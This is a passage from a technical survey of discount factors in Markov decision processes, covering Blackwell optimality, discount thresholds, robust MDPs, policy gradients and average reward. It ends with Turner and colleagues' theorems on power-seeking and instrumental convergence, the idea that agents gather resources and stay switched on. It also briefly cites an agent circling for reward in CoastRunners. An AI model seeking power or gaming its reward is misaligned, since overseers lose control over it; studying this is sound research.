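| B | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 1/(1−γ) − 1 | n = 0 |
| C | 1, 2, 1, 1, … | 1/(1−γ) + 1 − (1−γ) | n = 1 |
| D | 2, 1, 1, 1, … | 1/(1−γ) + 1 | none |

Plan A has an average reward of 0, while the others have an average reward of 1. Plan B has a bias of −1, compared with 1 for C and D. Plans C and D have the same rewards in a different order over the first two steps, so their values differ by only 1−γ. Dividing D's advantage over C by 1−γ gives 1, so D is better at n = 1 and is the Blackwell-optimal plan. An agent with γ below 8/9 would still choose plan A.

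Every policy that meets one criterion also meets all the earlier ones. Veinott showed that in an MDP with |S| states, a policy that is n-discount optimal for n = |S| is Blackwell-optimal, so higher values of n rule out no further policies. Later work lowered the required n somewhat.

Some algorithms can directly find a policy that stays optimal as γ approaches one. One that Michael O'Sullivan and Veinott published in 2017 solves a sequence of up to 3(|S| + 1) linear programs. A 1985 method treats γ as a variable and works through the range from 0 to 1, interval by interval. Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no available implementation of either algorithm. Solving an ordinary discounted problem is much simpler, but it requires knowing a γ that is high enough.

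### Two different thresholds

Even if a Blackwell-optimal policy is known to be optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards, solving the problem at a γ above 1/2 may not produce a Blackwell-optimal policy. Example 3.6 in Grand-Clément and Petrik shows this with an agent that chooses once among three actions, two of which (a₁ and a₃) were used earlier to illustrate a touching point.

| Action | Rewards | Discounted value | Optimal at |
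|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 | γ ≤ 1/4 and γ ≥ 1/2 |
| a₂ | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² | 1/4 ≤ γ ≤ 1/2 |
| a₃ | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | 1 − (16/9)(γ − 3/4)² | γ = 3/4 only |

Action a₁ is the only Blackwell-optimal choice, and it is optimal at every γ from 1/2 upwards. At γ = 3/4, however, a₃ ties with it, so a solver could return either action. As γ approaches 1, the value of a₃ falls to 8/9, while a₁ is still worth 1.

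The example has two thresholds. The lower one, γ(π), is the smallest discount factor from which a given Blackwell-optimal policy π stays optimal at all higher discount factors below 1. The higher one, the Blackwell discount factor γ_bw, is the smallest value such that, at every discount factor between it and 1, the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. Here γ(a₁) = 1/2 and γ_bw = 3/4.

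γ_bw is the last switch point, counting touching points, or 0 if there are none. Grand-Clément and Petrik say that earlier authors often overlooked the distinction. Dewanto and Gallagher, for instance, use the symbol γ_Bw for the lower threshold.

When γ lies between the two thresholds, γ(π) and γ_bw, an exact solution is still unlikely to give a policy that is not Blackwell-optimal. Such a policy can be optimal there only at values of γ where it ties with π. These values are isolated, so a γ chosen without regard to the rewards is unlikely to be one of them.

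An approximate algorithm can return a suboptimal policy. In the example, a₃ falls short of a₁ by less than half a per cent at every γ between 0.70 and 0.80, so an algorithm that stops within half a per cent of the optimum could return a₃ anywhere in that range.

### How close to 1 is close enough

The numbers of states and actions alone do not determine how close to 1 γ must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove this with two states. In one state the agent can stay and earn nothing, or pay 1 to move to the other state, where it earns a small reward ε on every later step. Moving is worth −1 + γε/(1−γ), which is positive only if

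γ > 1/(1+ε).

The agent makes the investment only if γ is above about 0.990 when ε = 0.01, or above about 0.999 when ε = 0.001. In general, its effective horizon must exceed 1 + 1/ε steps, one more than the investment takes to break even. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, γ_bw can be arbitrarily close to 1.

The result does not depend on the agent being unable to leave the second state. In a variant, the agent can go round a loop that gives a reward of −1 on one step and slightly more than 1 on the next. If the second reward is 1.001, the loop is worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.999.

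Any general bound must therefore take account of the rewards and transition probabilities. Theorem 4.4 in Grand-Clément and Petrik gives one for MDPs in which all these numbers are fractions with a common denominator m. If r_max is the largest reward in absolute value, then γ_bw < 1 − η, where

η = 1 / [2 · N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N], with N = 2|S| − 1 and L = 2 · |S| · r_max · m^(2|S|) · 4^|S|.

(The published theorem calls m the maximum bit-size, but its proof uses m as a common denominator, as the 2023 preprint does in its statement of the theorem.)

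The proof bounds how close to γ = 1 a tie between two policies can occur. Two policies tie when the numerator of the difference between their values, a polynomial in γ, equals zero. Multiplying this numerator by a power of m gives a polynomial with integer coefficients. Its degree is at most N, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most L. It always has a root at γ = 1. A 1979 theorem by Siegfried Rump gives a minimum distance, η, between any two different roots of such a polynomial, so no tie below 1 can be closer to 1 than η.

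For three states, deterministic moves and whole-number rewards between −10 and 10, m is 1, N is 5 and L is 3,840. This gives η ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻²², so the theorem guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy at a γ of about 1 − 4 × 10⁻²². Double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a computer using them would round this γ to 1. The effective horizon is about 2.3 × 10²¹ steps, which would take about 74 billion years at a thousand steps per second.

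This is a worst-case guarantee, and actual thresholds can be far lower. Suppose an agent with these three states can either stay where it is for a reward of 9 per step, or take two steps with a reward of −10 each to reach a state that gives 10 per step. Moving eventually raises the reward by only 1 per step, but it is the better choice whenever γ² exceeds 0.95, or γ exceeds about 0.975.

Much of the gap comes from using a theorem about any two roots when one of them is known to be 1. A short argument does better. Let x = 1−γ and rewrite the numerator in powers of x. The coefficients are still integers, and for three states none exceeds 10L = 38,400 in absolute value, because 10 is the largest binomial coefficient for a polynomial of degree 5. Let xʲ be the lowest power that appears. Its coefficient is at least 1 in absolute value, and at a tie the higher powers must cancel it. Hence

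xʲ ≤ 38,400 · (xʲ⁺¹ + xʲ⁺² + …) = 38,400 · xʲ⁺¹/(1−x),

which gives x ≥ 1/38,401. For this class of problems γ_bw is therefore below 0.999975. With 10 states and the same kind of rewards, the argument gives about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, whereas the published formula gives about 1 − 10⁻¹⁷³.

In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) themselves describe the published bound on γ_bw as too close to 1 for practical use, even in very simple problems. Its value is mainly theoretical. It doesn't need the assumptions about the MDP that earlier methods relied on to find average-optimal policies by solving a discounted problem. One common assumption, that every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, is computationally hard to check in general.

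The bound also leads to a polynomial-time algorithm. Although η is tiny, the number of digits needed to write it down grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so a linear-programming method with exact arithmetic can handle it. Value iteration does not run in polynomial time here, because its number of passes grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

### Rounding errors when γ is very near 1

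Every γ above γ_bw gives a Blackwell-optimal policy in theory, but Dewanto and Gallagher warn against choosing the highest γ that the computer can represent. With finite precision, a γ too close to 1 may produce a policy that is optimal only for the average or the bias. They recommend a γ of at least γ_bw but below an upper limit that depends on the implementation.

When γ is very close to one, rounding can hide which plan is better. In the table of four plans, C and D are both worth about 1/(1−γ), and D is better by 1−γ. As γ rises, their values grow and the difference between them shrinks. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, both are worth about a billion and differ by a billionth. Double-precision numbers near a billion are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the computer stores the same value for both plans.

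In double precision, the difference disappears when γ is around 1 − 10⁻⁸. In single precision, which is common in neural-network training, it disappears at around 0.9998. The threshold in this example is 8/9, so the range of safe values is wide, and γ = 0.99 is well inside it. For a problem with a threshold above 0.9998, single precision might leave no safe values.

An agent that learns from samples faces a similar problem at much lower values of γ, because the noise in its estimates is usually far larger than a rounding error. But the loss from confusing C with D is tiny at any γ near 1, so rounding and noise matter much more when a designer needs the exact Blackwell-optimal policy than when a nearly optimal one will do.

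### Problems with no Blackwell-optimal policy

Blackwell's theorem requires a finite MDP. In Lattimore and Hutter's stopping problem, which has infinitely many states, the optimal plan keeps changing as γ approaches 1, so no single plan is optimal for every γ near 1.

The theorem can also fail with finitely many states and actions if the agent does not know the transition probabilities. A robust MDP replaces the known probabilities with a set of possibilities, called the uncertainty set, and judges each policy by its worst case within that set. Grand-Clément and colleagues give a simple robust MDP without a Blackwell-optimal policy. The agent acts once, and the same unknown number p, between 0 and 1, affects both of its actions:

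- Action a₁ pays 1 per step forever, starting now, with probability p. Otherwise it pays nothing.
- Action a₂ pays a single reward of 1 now with probability p. Otherwise it pays nothing now and 1 on every later step.

A low p is bad for a₁ and a high p is bad for a₂, so the agent can protect itself by choosing at random. If it takes a₁ with probability x, its expected return is (1−x)γ/(1−γ) when p = 0 and 1 + xγ/(1−γ) when p = 1. The worst case is the lower of the two. For γ of at least 1/2, the agent does best by making them equal, which gives

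x = 1 − 1/(2γ).

The best x is about 0.444 at γ = 0.9, 0.495 at γ = 0.99 and 0.4995 at γ = 0.999. It approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, and each γ has its own unique best policy. There is no last switch point because the best policy changes continuously.

Ignoring this lowers the worst-case return only slightly here. An agent that always uses x = 1/2 has a worst-case return of γ/(2(1−γ)), which is half a unit below the optimum at every γ. At γ = 0.99, that is 49.5 instead of 50. The loss per step approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

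In another example, the loss does not vanish. Grand-Clément and colleagues adapt a game called the Big Match, in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop or continue. Let q be a fixed number between 0 and 1 that the agent does not know. If the agent stops, then with probability q it earns 1 per step forever, and otherwise it earns nothing. While it continues, it earns 1 with probability 1−q at each step.

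The policy that is optimal for the discounted return stops with probability 1−γ at every step. It therefore continues for about one effective horizon on average, and its worst-case discounted return is about half the maximum. But the agent is certain to stop eventually, and if q = 0 it earns nothing after that, so the policy's worst-case long-run average is zero, however close γ is to 1.

A policy that tosses a coin once at the start, then either stops immediately or continues forever, guarantees a long-run average reward of 1/2 whatever q is. It has to remember whether the first step has passed, so a policy that looks only at the current state cannot do the same. Raising γ therefore never leads to the policy with the best long-run average in this problem, whereas in an ordinary finite MDP it always does once γ exceeds γ_bw.

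In both examples, a single unknown number affects both of the agent's actions. When the uncertainty in a robust MDP is instead separate for each combination of state and action, the agent has no need to randomise, so there are only finitely many policies to compare. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that in this case there is always a discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy that assigns one action to each state is also average-optimal. Their proof does not show how to calculate that discount factor.

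Even with separate uncertainty, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist. The worst-case transition probabilities for an action can change with γ, moving along the boundary of the uncertainty set. In the paper's example, the boundaries for two actions cross infinitely often, so the better action keeps alternating as γ approaches 1. Some policy is still nearly optimal for γ near 1. For any tolerance ε above zero, the gap between its worst-case value and the optimum, multiplied by 1−γ, is at most ε for every γ close enough to 1. The policies with this property are exactly the average-optimal ones.

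The construction needs an unusual uncertainty set. The paper shows that Blackwell-optimal policies and a threshold γ_bw do exist if the set is "definable", which roughly means that it has a finite description using polynomials and exponentials. Definable sets include the ones researchers normally use, such as all probability distributions within a given distance of an estimate. Functions like sin(1/x), which oscillate infinitely often near zero, are not definable.

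Blackwell's theorem also needs changes if the agent cares about risk as well as expected return. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, consider an agent that maximises

(1/θ) · ln E[e^(θS)],

where S is the discounted return. A negative θ penalises variable returns and a positive θ favours them. After n steps, discounting has multiplied everything still to come by γⁿ, which has the same effect as replacing θ with θγⁿ. The agent therefore becomes less sensitive to risk as time passes, and its best action in a given state may depend on the step as well as the state. There are infinitely many such time-dependent policies, so the argument from finitely many switch points no longer works.

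A weaker result holds if every action gives the agent a positive probability of moving from any state to any other in a single step. For any step n, if γ is close enough to 1, the agent can apply the rule that the discounted-optimal policy follows at step n to every step, and the resulting policy is average-optimal. How close γ must be can depend on n.

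## What can be proved about training with one discount factor and judging by another

An agent earns 1 per step where it is. It can instead walk for 100 steps, earning nothing on the way, to a place that pays 2 per step from then on. Staying has a discounted value of 1/(1−γ) and moving has a value of 2γ¹⁰⁰/(1−γ), so moving is better only if

γ¹⁰⁰ > 1/2, or γ > (1/2)^(1/100) ≈ 0.9931.

At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and moving 73, so the optimal policy is to stay. But if the designer judges the agent by its undiscounted total over 1,000 steps, staying earns 1,000 and moving earns 1,800. The agent solves its training problem exactly but collects 44 per cent less than it could. Moving gives a higher undiscounted total in any run of more than 200 steps.

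Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, calls such problems "distracting". The agent can stay indefinitely at a small reward r_d or at a larger reward R_max that is D steps away. The threshold is

γ* = (r_d / R_max)^(1/D),

which gives 0.9931 for rewards of 1 and 2 that are 100 steps apart. A designer who knows all three numbers can choose a γ above the threshold, but knowing only two is not enough. For any γ below 1, the threshold is higher than γ if the walk is long enough, or if the larger reward is only slightly larger. At γ = 0.999, for example, the agent ignores a doubled reward that is 693 steps away.

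Just above the threshold, the two options have almost the same value, so an approximate algorithm can still return the wrong one. At γ = 0.9931, moving is worth 145.04 and staying is worth 144.93, although moving earns twice as much per step in the long run.

Denis suggests that a low γ could also explain a well-known failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an OpenAI agent drove in circles collecting rewards instead of finishing the race. OpenAI blamed a faulty reward function. A higher γ would help only if finishing the race yielded more discounted reward than circling at that γ, which Denis does not establish.

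### How much a lower discount factor can cost

Suppose the agent trains with a discount factor γ, and the designer judges it by its discounted return at a higher value, γ_eval. If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the agent finds an optimal policy for γ, then from any state

loss ≤ R_max · [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] = R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / [(1−γ_eval)(1−γ)].

The bound is the difference between the two effective horizons, multiplied by the largest reward. It appears in Petrik and Scherrer's *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* and again in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015).

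A short proof compares the trained policy π with a policy π* that is optimal at γ_eval. Because no reward is negative, π is worth at least as much at γ_eval as at γ, and at γ it is worth at least as much as π*. So the loss is at most the value of π* at γ_eval minus its value at γ. That difference is the sum of (γ_evalᵗ − γᵗ)rₜ, which is largest when every reward equals R_max.

For training at γ = 0.9 and evaluation at γ_eval = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 100 − 10 = 90 times R_max. No policy can earn more than 100 times R_max in this evaluation, so the bound rules out very little. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 per cent of that maximum would require a training horizon of at least 90 steps, or a γ of at least about 0.989.

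When Petrik and Scherrer call the bound tight, they are referring to the gap between the optimal values at the two discount factors. If the agent has only one action, which gives a reward of R_max at every step, that gap is exactly 90 times R_max, but the agent loses nothing because it has no other action to choose.

The actual loss can still come close to the bound. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 per step for k steps and then nothing, while the other gives nothing for k steps and then 1 per step forever. The agent takes the first path whenever γᵏ is below 1/2. The table uses the smallest such k, with γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1.

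| Training γ | k | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 98 | 96.0 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 90 | 86.4 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 80 | 73.7 |
| 0.98 | 35 | 50 | 40.7 |

The bound is therefore fairly tight in the worst case, but it can far exceed the actual loss on a particular problem. For example, the loss is zero if no switch point lies between the training and evaluation discounts. The same argument covers the opening example, where policies are judged by total undiscounted reward over 1,000 steps. The bound there is about 900 times R_max, or 1,800, while the actual loss is 800.

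In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for features of the rewards and transitions that give a better estimate of the loss when the agent's model is accurate. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the same work also shows the loss doesn't always fall as the training γ rises. For example, in the earlier choice between a single reward of 90 and the sequence 81, 28 and −20, the single reward is slightly better when evaluated at γ = 0.95. An agent trained at γ = 0.3 takes it, but an agent trained at γ = 0.7 takes the sequence.

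### When limited data favours a lower γ

If the agent knows the environment exactly and finds an optimal policy for the γ it trains with, training at γ_eval is always at least as good as training at a lower γ. A lower γ can be better when the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities from data.

Suppose a sturdy machine gives a reward of 2 per step forever. A fragile machine takes one step to set up, which gives no reward, and then gives 3 per step, but has a 10 per cent chance of breaking for good after each rewarded step. At γ_eval = 0.99, the sturdy machine is worth 200 and the fragile one about 27. The agent doesn't know how often the fragile machine breaks, so it watches it run for 20 steps. There is a 12 per cent chance that the agent sees no breakdowns and concludes that the machine never breaks.

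If the agent sees no breakdowns in 20 observations and plans with γ = 0.99, it values the fragile machine at 297 and chooses it, which loses about 173. Averaged over all possible data, the loss is about 21. If it plans with γ = 0.6, it always chooses the sturdy machine, because at that γ even a fragile machine that never broke would not make up for the unpaid step. A wrong estimate therefore can't mislead it. However, if the fragile machine really never broke, the agent would still choose the sturdy one and lose 97. With 100 observations instead of 20, the chance of seeing no breakdowns falls to about 1 in 38,000, so there is little reason to lower γ.

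Jiang and colleagues generalise this by counting the policies that the data could lead the agent to choose. They hold the states, actions and rewards fixed and let the transition probabilities vary freely. A policy belongs to the set Π(γ) if it is optimal at γ for at least one choice of transition probabilities. Their Theorem 1 has three parts:

- If each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward, Π(0) contains exactly one policy.
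- If γ is at most γ′, every policy in Π(γ) is also in Π(γ′).
- Unless the highest available reward is the same in every state, some γ below 1 gives a set of at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

With 10 states and two actions, the set therefore grows from one policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible ones.

The proof of the second part slows the environment down. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ for some transition probabilities. At each step, let the agent now stay where it is with probability

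α = (1 − γ/γ′)/(1−γ),

and otherwise move as before. For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, α is 10/11, so each move takes 11 steps on average. The expected discount over those steps at 0.99 is exactly 0.9. Every policy's value in the slower environment is its old value multiplied by (1−γ)/(1−γ′), which is 10 in this case. The ranking of the policies is unchanged, so the same policy is optimal at γ′.

The third part uses a construction with two special states, one offering the highest reward in the problem and the other a lower maximum. In each remaining state, the action the policy chooses leads permanently to the better special state, and every other action leads permanently to the worse one. When γ is close enough to 1, this lasting difference in reward outweighs any immediate reward, so any choice of actions in the remaining states can be made optimal.

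By the theorem, a policy that is optimal at γ = 0.3 in one environment must also be optimal at γ = 0.7 in some environment with the same rewards, but not necessarily in the same environment. So the theorem does not imply that a particular environment has more optimal policies at a higher γ. The reward function has to stay fixed because, if it could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every γ.

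The size of the set enters the bound in Theorem 2 of Jiang and colleagues. The agent knows the rewards, observes n transitions for each combination of state and action, and plans as if its estimates were exact. With probability at least 1−δ,

loss ≤ R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / [(1−γ_eval)(1−γ)] + [2R_max/(1−γ)²] · √( ln(2|S||A||Π(γ)|/δ) / (2n) ).

The first term is the loss from planning with a lower γ, and it falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from errors in the estimates, and it grows with γ. An error at one step can distort the value of everything that follows, and these errors can accumulate over the whole effective horizon, which is why 1−γ is squared. More data reduces the second term, so the γ that minimises the bound moves closer to γ_eval.

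The bound gives the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to the best γ. With 10 states, two actions, 20 observations of each state-action pair, γ_eval = 0.99 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, where it is 99.8 times R_max. The largest possible loss is 100 times R_max. At γ = 0.9, the bound is about 207 times R_max if Π(γ) contains all 1,024 policies. Denis also objects that bounds of this kind can exceed the largest possible loss. The agent would need about 11,000 observations of each pair for the bound to be lowest at γ = 0.9, but intermediate values of γ worked best with far less data in simulations by Jiang and colleagues.

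A second version of the bound also covers unknown rewards. It replaces the number of policies with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Jiang and colleagues observe in simulations that this measure rises with γ, but they do not prove it.

### When approximate values favour a lower γ

A lower γ can also help when the agent knows the transition probabilities but can only approximate the values of states, for example because there are too many to list. Petrik and Scherrer assume that each update of the value estimates has an error of at most εR_max/(1−γ). The standard error analysis then adds

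2γεR_max/(1−γ)³

to the bound on the loss. For γ_eval = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the total is lowest at a training γ of about 0.77.

However, Petrik and Scherrer show that the cubed term is much too large when γ is near 1. The policy's loss cannot grow faster than 1/(1−γ), because the values grow no faster than that. Lowering γ may therefore reduce the loss from approximation no faster than it increases the loss from discounting, so the standard bound does not explain why a lower γ helps.

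Their alternative explanation is that rewards may be rare while approximation errors occur at every step. If a reward of 1 arrives every tenth step, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the discounted value by about 8.9, compared with 90 if it arrives at every step. If the approximation errors are equally large in both cases, lowering γ to reduce them is more likely to be worthwhile when rewards are rare. But the return is also about a tenth as large, so the proportion lost is almost the same (85 per cent instead of 90). The explanation therefore depends on the errors not shrinking along with the rewards.

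### The missing γᵗ in policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy in the direction that raises its return. For the discounted return from the start of a run, that direction is

E[ Σ γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ln π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where Q(s, a) is the discounted value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The gradient ∇ln π gives the change in the parameters that makes the action more likely. Most implementations keep the γ inside Q but leave out the factor γᵗ in front. Philip Thomas drew attention to this omission in 2014.

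Without the factor γᵗ, a decision counts equally whether it comes early or late in the run. If every state has its own parameters, omitting γᵗ changes how fast the policy learns in each state but not which action the update favours there. If states share parameters, as in a neural network, the update has to trade states off against each other, and omitting γᵗ can change the result.

Suppose an agent makes two decisions, 100 steps apart, and cannot tell them apart, so it presses a button with the same probability in both. Pressing costs 1 the first time. The second time it pays 4 immediately and costs 5 after another 100 steps. Not pressing gives nothing. With γ = 0.99, the effect of always pressing depends on the calculation:

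| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Undiscounted total | −1 + 4 − 5 = −2 |
| Discounted return from the start | −1 + 0.366 × 4 − 0.134 × 5 ≈ −0.21 |
| Sum that drives the update without γᵗ | −1 + (4 − 0.366 × 5) ≈ 1.17 |

The update without γᵗ is positive, so the agent learns to press every time, which is the worst policy by both the discounted and the undiscounted standard. The update discounts the delayed penalty of 5 relative to the second decision but does not discount the second decision relative to the first.

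Chris Nota and Philip Thomas published a counterexample of this kind in 2020. They also proved that the update without γᵗ is, in general, not the gradient of any function. A function's mixed second derivatives have to match, and the corresponding derivatives of this update do not. So there is no single objective that all such algorithms maximise, which answers the question Zhang and colleagues described as open.

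Restoring γᵗ would make the update match the discounted objective, but that objective may not match the evaluation. At γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would have a weight of only 0.0066, so the agent would learn very little from the later part of each run. If the designer judges the agent by undiscounted reward, the later steps matter as much as the early ones.

### Time limits

The best policy for a run of fixed length depends on how much time is left. In the opening example, an agent at the first place should move if more than 200 steps remain and stay if fewer do. A policy that depends only on the agent's location cannot do both, whatever γ it was trained with.

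A time limit during training can also make an agent short-sighted. Suppose each training run lasts 150 steps and the algorithm assigns no value to anything after the cut-off. Staying earns 150 and moving earns 100, so the agent learns to stay even with γ = 1. If the designer later judges this agent over 1,000 steps, it does as badly as the agent trained with γ = 0.99.

Fabio Pardo and colleagues argued in 2018 that if the time limit is part of the task, the agent should be able to observe the time remaining. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, they argued, the algorithm should add its estimate of the value that would have followed the cut-off.

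A time limit is also a special case of a discount factor that changes over time, with a value of 1 before the limit and 0 at the limit. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) studies a general model in which the discount can depend on the time and on the transition. Some discounts may exceed 1, as long as the total weight on future rewards stays bounded. An optimal policy still exists, but its action in a given state may depend on the time.

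This lets designers change the optimal policy without changing the rewards. In the opening example, the designer could set the discount to 1 for the 100 steps of walking and to 0.99 everywhere else. Moving would then be worth 200 and staying 100, so the agent would move.

### A discount factor that changes as the agent acts

In Chen and Allen's model, each discount applies to a particular time and transition, so the relative weight of two future rewards stays the same as they get closer. The agent therefore has no reason to abandon its plan just because time has passed, unlike an agent that applies one constant γ to its whole future today and a different one tomorrow.

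*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent can receive 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 the agent uses γ = 0.95, values the options at 85.7 and 89.6, and plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 its γ falls to 0.75 and the values become 56.3 and 46.4, so it switches to the 100.

If the agent knows how its γ will change, it can take its own later choices into account. Gan and colleagues treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. They look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, a plan in which each player's action is the best response to what the later players will do. In one of their examples, the agent has γ = 0.1 at the first step and γ = 0.8 afterwards. In equilibrium, its first action is one that no agent with a constant γ of 0.1 or 0.8 would choose.

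Such an equilibrium always exists, but it can be much harder to compute than an optimal policy for a constant γ. Polynomial-time algorithms can find the optimal policy, but none can decide in every case whether some equilibrium starts with a given action, because that problem is EXPTIME-hard.

These results concern an agent whose γ changes while it carries out a plan. Engineers sometimes raise γ gradually during training to make learning easier. If the agent then learns an optimal policy for the final γ, the earlier values don't affect which policies are optimal.

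### The case for average reward

In a continuing task, which has no natural end, one can avoid choosing γ by maximising the long-run average reward per step. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto argue for this in the 2018 edition of their textbook, and Abhishek Naik and colleagues developed the argument in 2019.

In a finite MDP, an agent that can choose its action separately in each state always has a policy that is best from every state. An agent that uses approximation, with parameters shared across states, may have no such policy. One of its available policies may be better from some states and another from others, so the designer needs weights to combine the values of different states into one score. A continuing task doesn't restart, so the weights can't come from how often each state is a starting state. A natural alternative is to weight each state s by d(s), the long-run fraction of time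 the policy spends in s.

With these weights, γ no longer affects the ranking of policies. Let J be the weighted average of the policy's discounted values, and let g be its average reward per step. Substituting the Bellman equation into the definition of J gives

J = Σ d(s) V(π, s) = Σ d(s) R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ d(s) Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(π, s′).

The first term on the right is g. In the second, d is the long-run distribution, so taking one more step leaves it unchanged, and the double sum is J again. Hence

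J = g + γJ, or J = g/(1−γ).

A policy that alternates between rewards of 0 and 2 has an average reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, its two states are worth 9.47 and 10.53, which average to 10, or 1/(1−0.9). Changing γ would multiply every policy's average value by the same factor, so the policy with the highest average value is always the one with the highest average reward.

This is consistent with the existence of switch points, because the identity weights each policy's values by that policy's own long-run distribution. In the opening example, an agent that moves spends almost all its time at the second place, so it scores 2/(1−γ), while an agent that stays scores 1/(1−γ). Moving scores higher at every γ, even 0, because the 100 unrewarded steps have no weight in the long run. If both policies instead start from the first place, those steps count, and which policy scores higher depends on γ.

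The identity also requires γ to be the same for every transition, because a varying discount would not factor out of the sum. If the environment has several regions that the agent cannot leave, the long-run distribution can depend on where the agent starts.

Dewanto and Gallagher use the same identity to explain what policy-gradient methods approximate when they omit γᵗ. If the agent samples states from its long-run distribution, the gradient of the average reward equals the update without γᵗ plus a term multiplied by 1−γ. Algorithms usually ignore that term because it depends on how the policy changes the distribution, which is hard to estimate. The term vanishes as γ approaches 1, so although the update is not exactly the gradient of any function, it is close to the gradient of the average reward when γ is near 1.

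Defenders of discounting can reply that the designer can instead choose a fixed distribution of starting states. The discounted return from those states is a well-defined objective, even for an agent with shared parameters, and the policy that maximizes it can depend on γ. But in a continuing task, this objective gives most of its weight to the beginning of the run.

Discounting is also appropriate when γ describes something real, such as an interest rate or the chance that the process ends. If a process has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, the agent may never reach the long-run distribution that determines the average reward.

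Average reward can also match a finite evaluation poorly. If the walk in the opening example took 600 steps instead of 100, moving would earn 800 over a 1,000-step run and staying would earn 1,000. Moving would still have the higher long-run average reward, even if the walk took a million steps. Dewanto and Gallagher argue that average reward usually matches fixed-length evaluations better than discounted reward does, but this requires the agent to settle into its long-run behaviour early in the run.

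Average reward is also harder to optimize, because the average-reward version of value iteration may not converge. A designer who wants to maximize average reward can therefore use a γ below 1 to approximate it.

For tasks that end, Dewanto and Gallagher propose an environment that restarts after each episode, with one zero-reward step for the reset, so that the average reward is no longer zero for every policy. The agent then maximises average reward per step, which can rank policies differently from total reward per episode. Suppose one policy earns 5 in a 10-step episode and another earns 20 in a 100-step episode. With the reset included, the first averages 0.45 per step and the second 0.20, so the first is better by average reward even though the second has the higher total per episode.

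## Theorems on power-seeking and keeping options open

For a fixed reward function, one can calculate which policy is optimal at each γ. Researchers have also kept the environment fixed, varied the reward function, and studied which actions are optimal for most reward functions. This work grew out of a debate about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, because these help with almost any goal. Critics replied that people who expect this are projecting human drives onto machines. Turner and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute by proving theorems about MDPs. Some of their results hold at every γ, and others hold only for agents that maximise the long-run average reward.

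### One exit or several

Suppose an agent chooses once between left and right. Left leads to a terminal state, which the agent can never leave and which gives its reward at every step. Right leads to a hub, which gives its reward once, and from there the agent moves to any one of n other terminal states. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all the rewards before it chooses.

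Let L be the reward of the left terminal state, H the hub's reward and M the highest reward among the n exits. Counted from the first stop, left is worth L/(1−γ) and right is worth H + γM/(1−γ). Multiplying both by 1−γ shows that right is better when

L < (1−γ)H + γM.

The right-hand side is between 0 and 1, and a uniform L is below any number x in that range with probability x. The probability that right is optimal is therefore the average of the right-hand side. H averages 1/2 and the highest of n uniform numbers averages n/(n+1), so

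P(right is optimal) = (1−γ)/2 + γn/(n+1).

Turner and colleagues call this chance the optimality probability of the action.

| γ | 1 exit | 3 exits | 10 exits | 100 exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.705 | 0.745 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.868 | 0.941 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.748 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Limit as γ → 1 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.990 |

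At γ = 0 the agent compares only L and H, so the exits beyond the hub make no difference. As γ rises, the choice of exit matters more relative to the hub's single reward.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A natural measure is the optimal value V⋆(s) of a state, averaged over reward functions. This has two drawbacks: it includes the reward of s itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their measure, POWER, corrects both:

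POWER(s, γ) = [(1−γ)/γ] · E[V⋆(s) − R(s)],

where the average E is over the distribution of reward functions. An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

In the hub example, a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2 and a hub with n exits has a POWER of n/(n+1), for any γ. With three exits, going right therefore gains 0.25 in POWER at both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The optimality probability of going right still rises with γ, because the hub's own reward, which POWER leaves out, matters less as γ increases.

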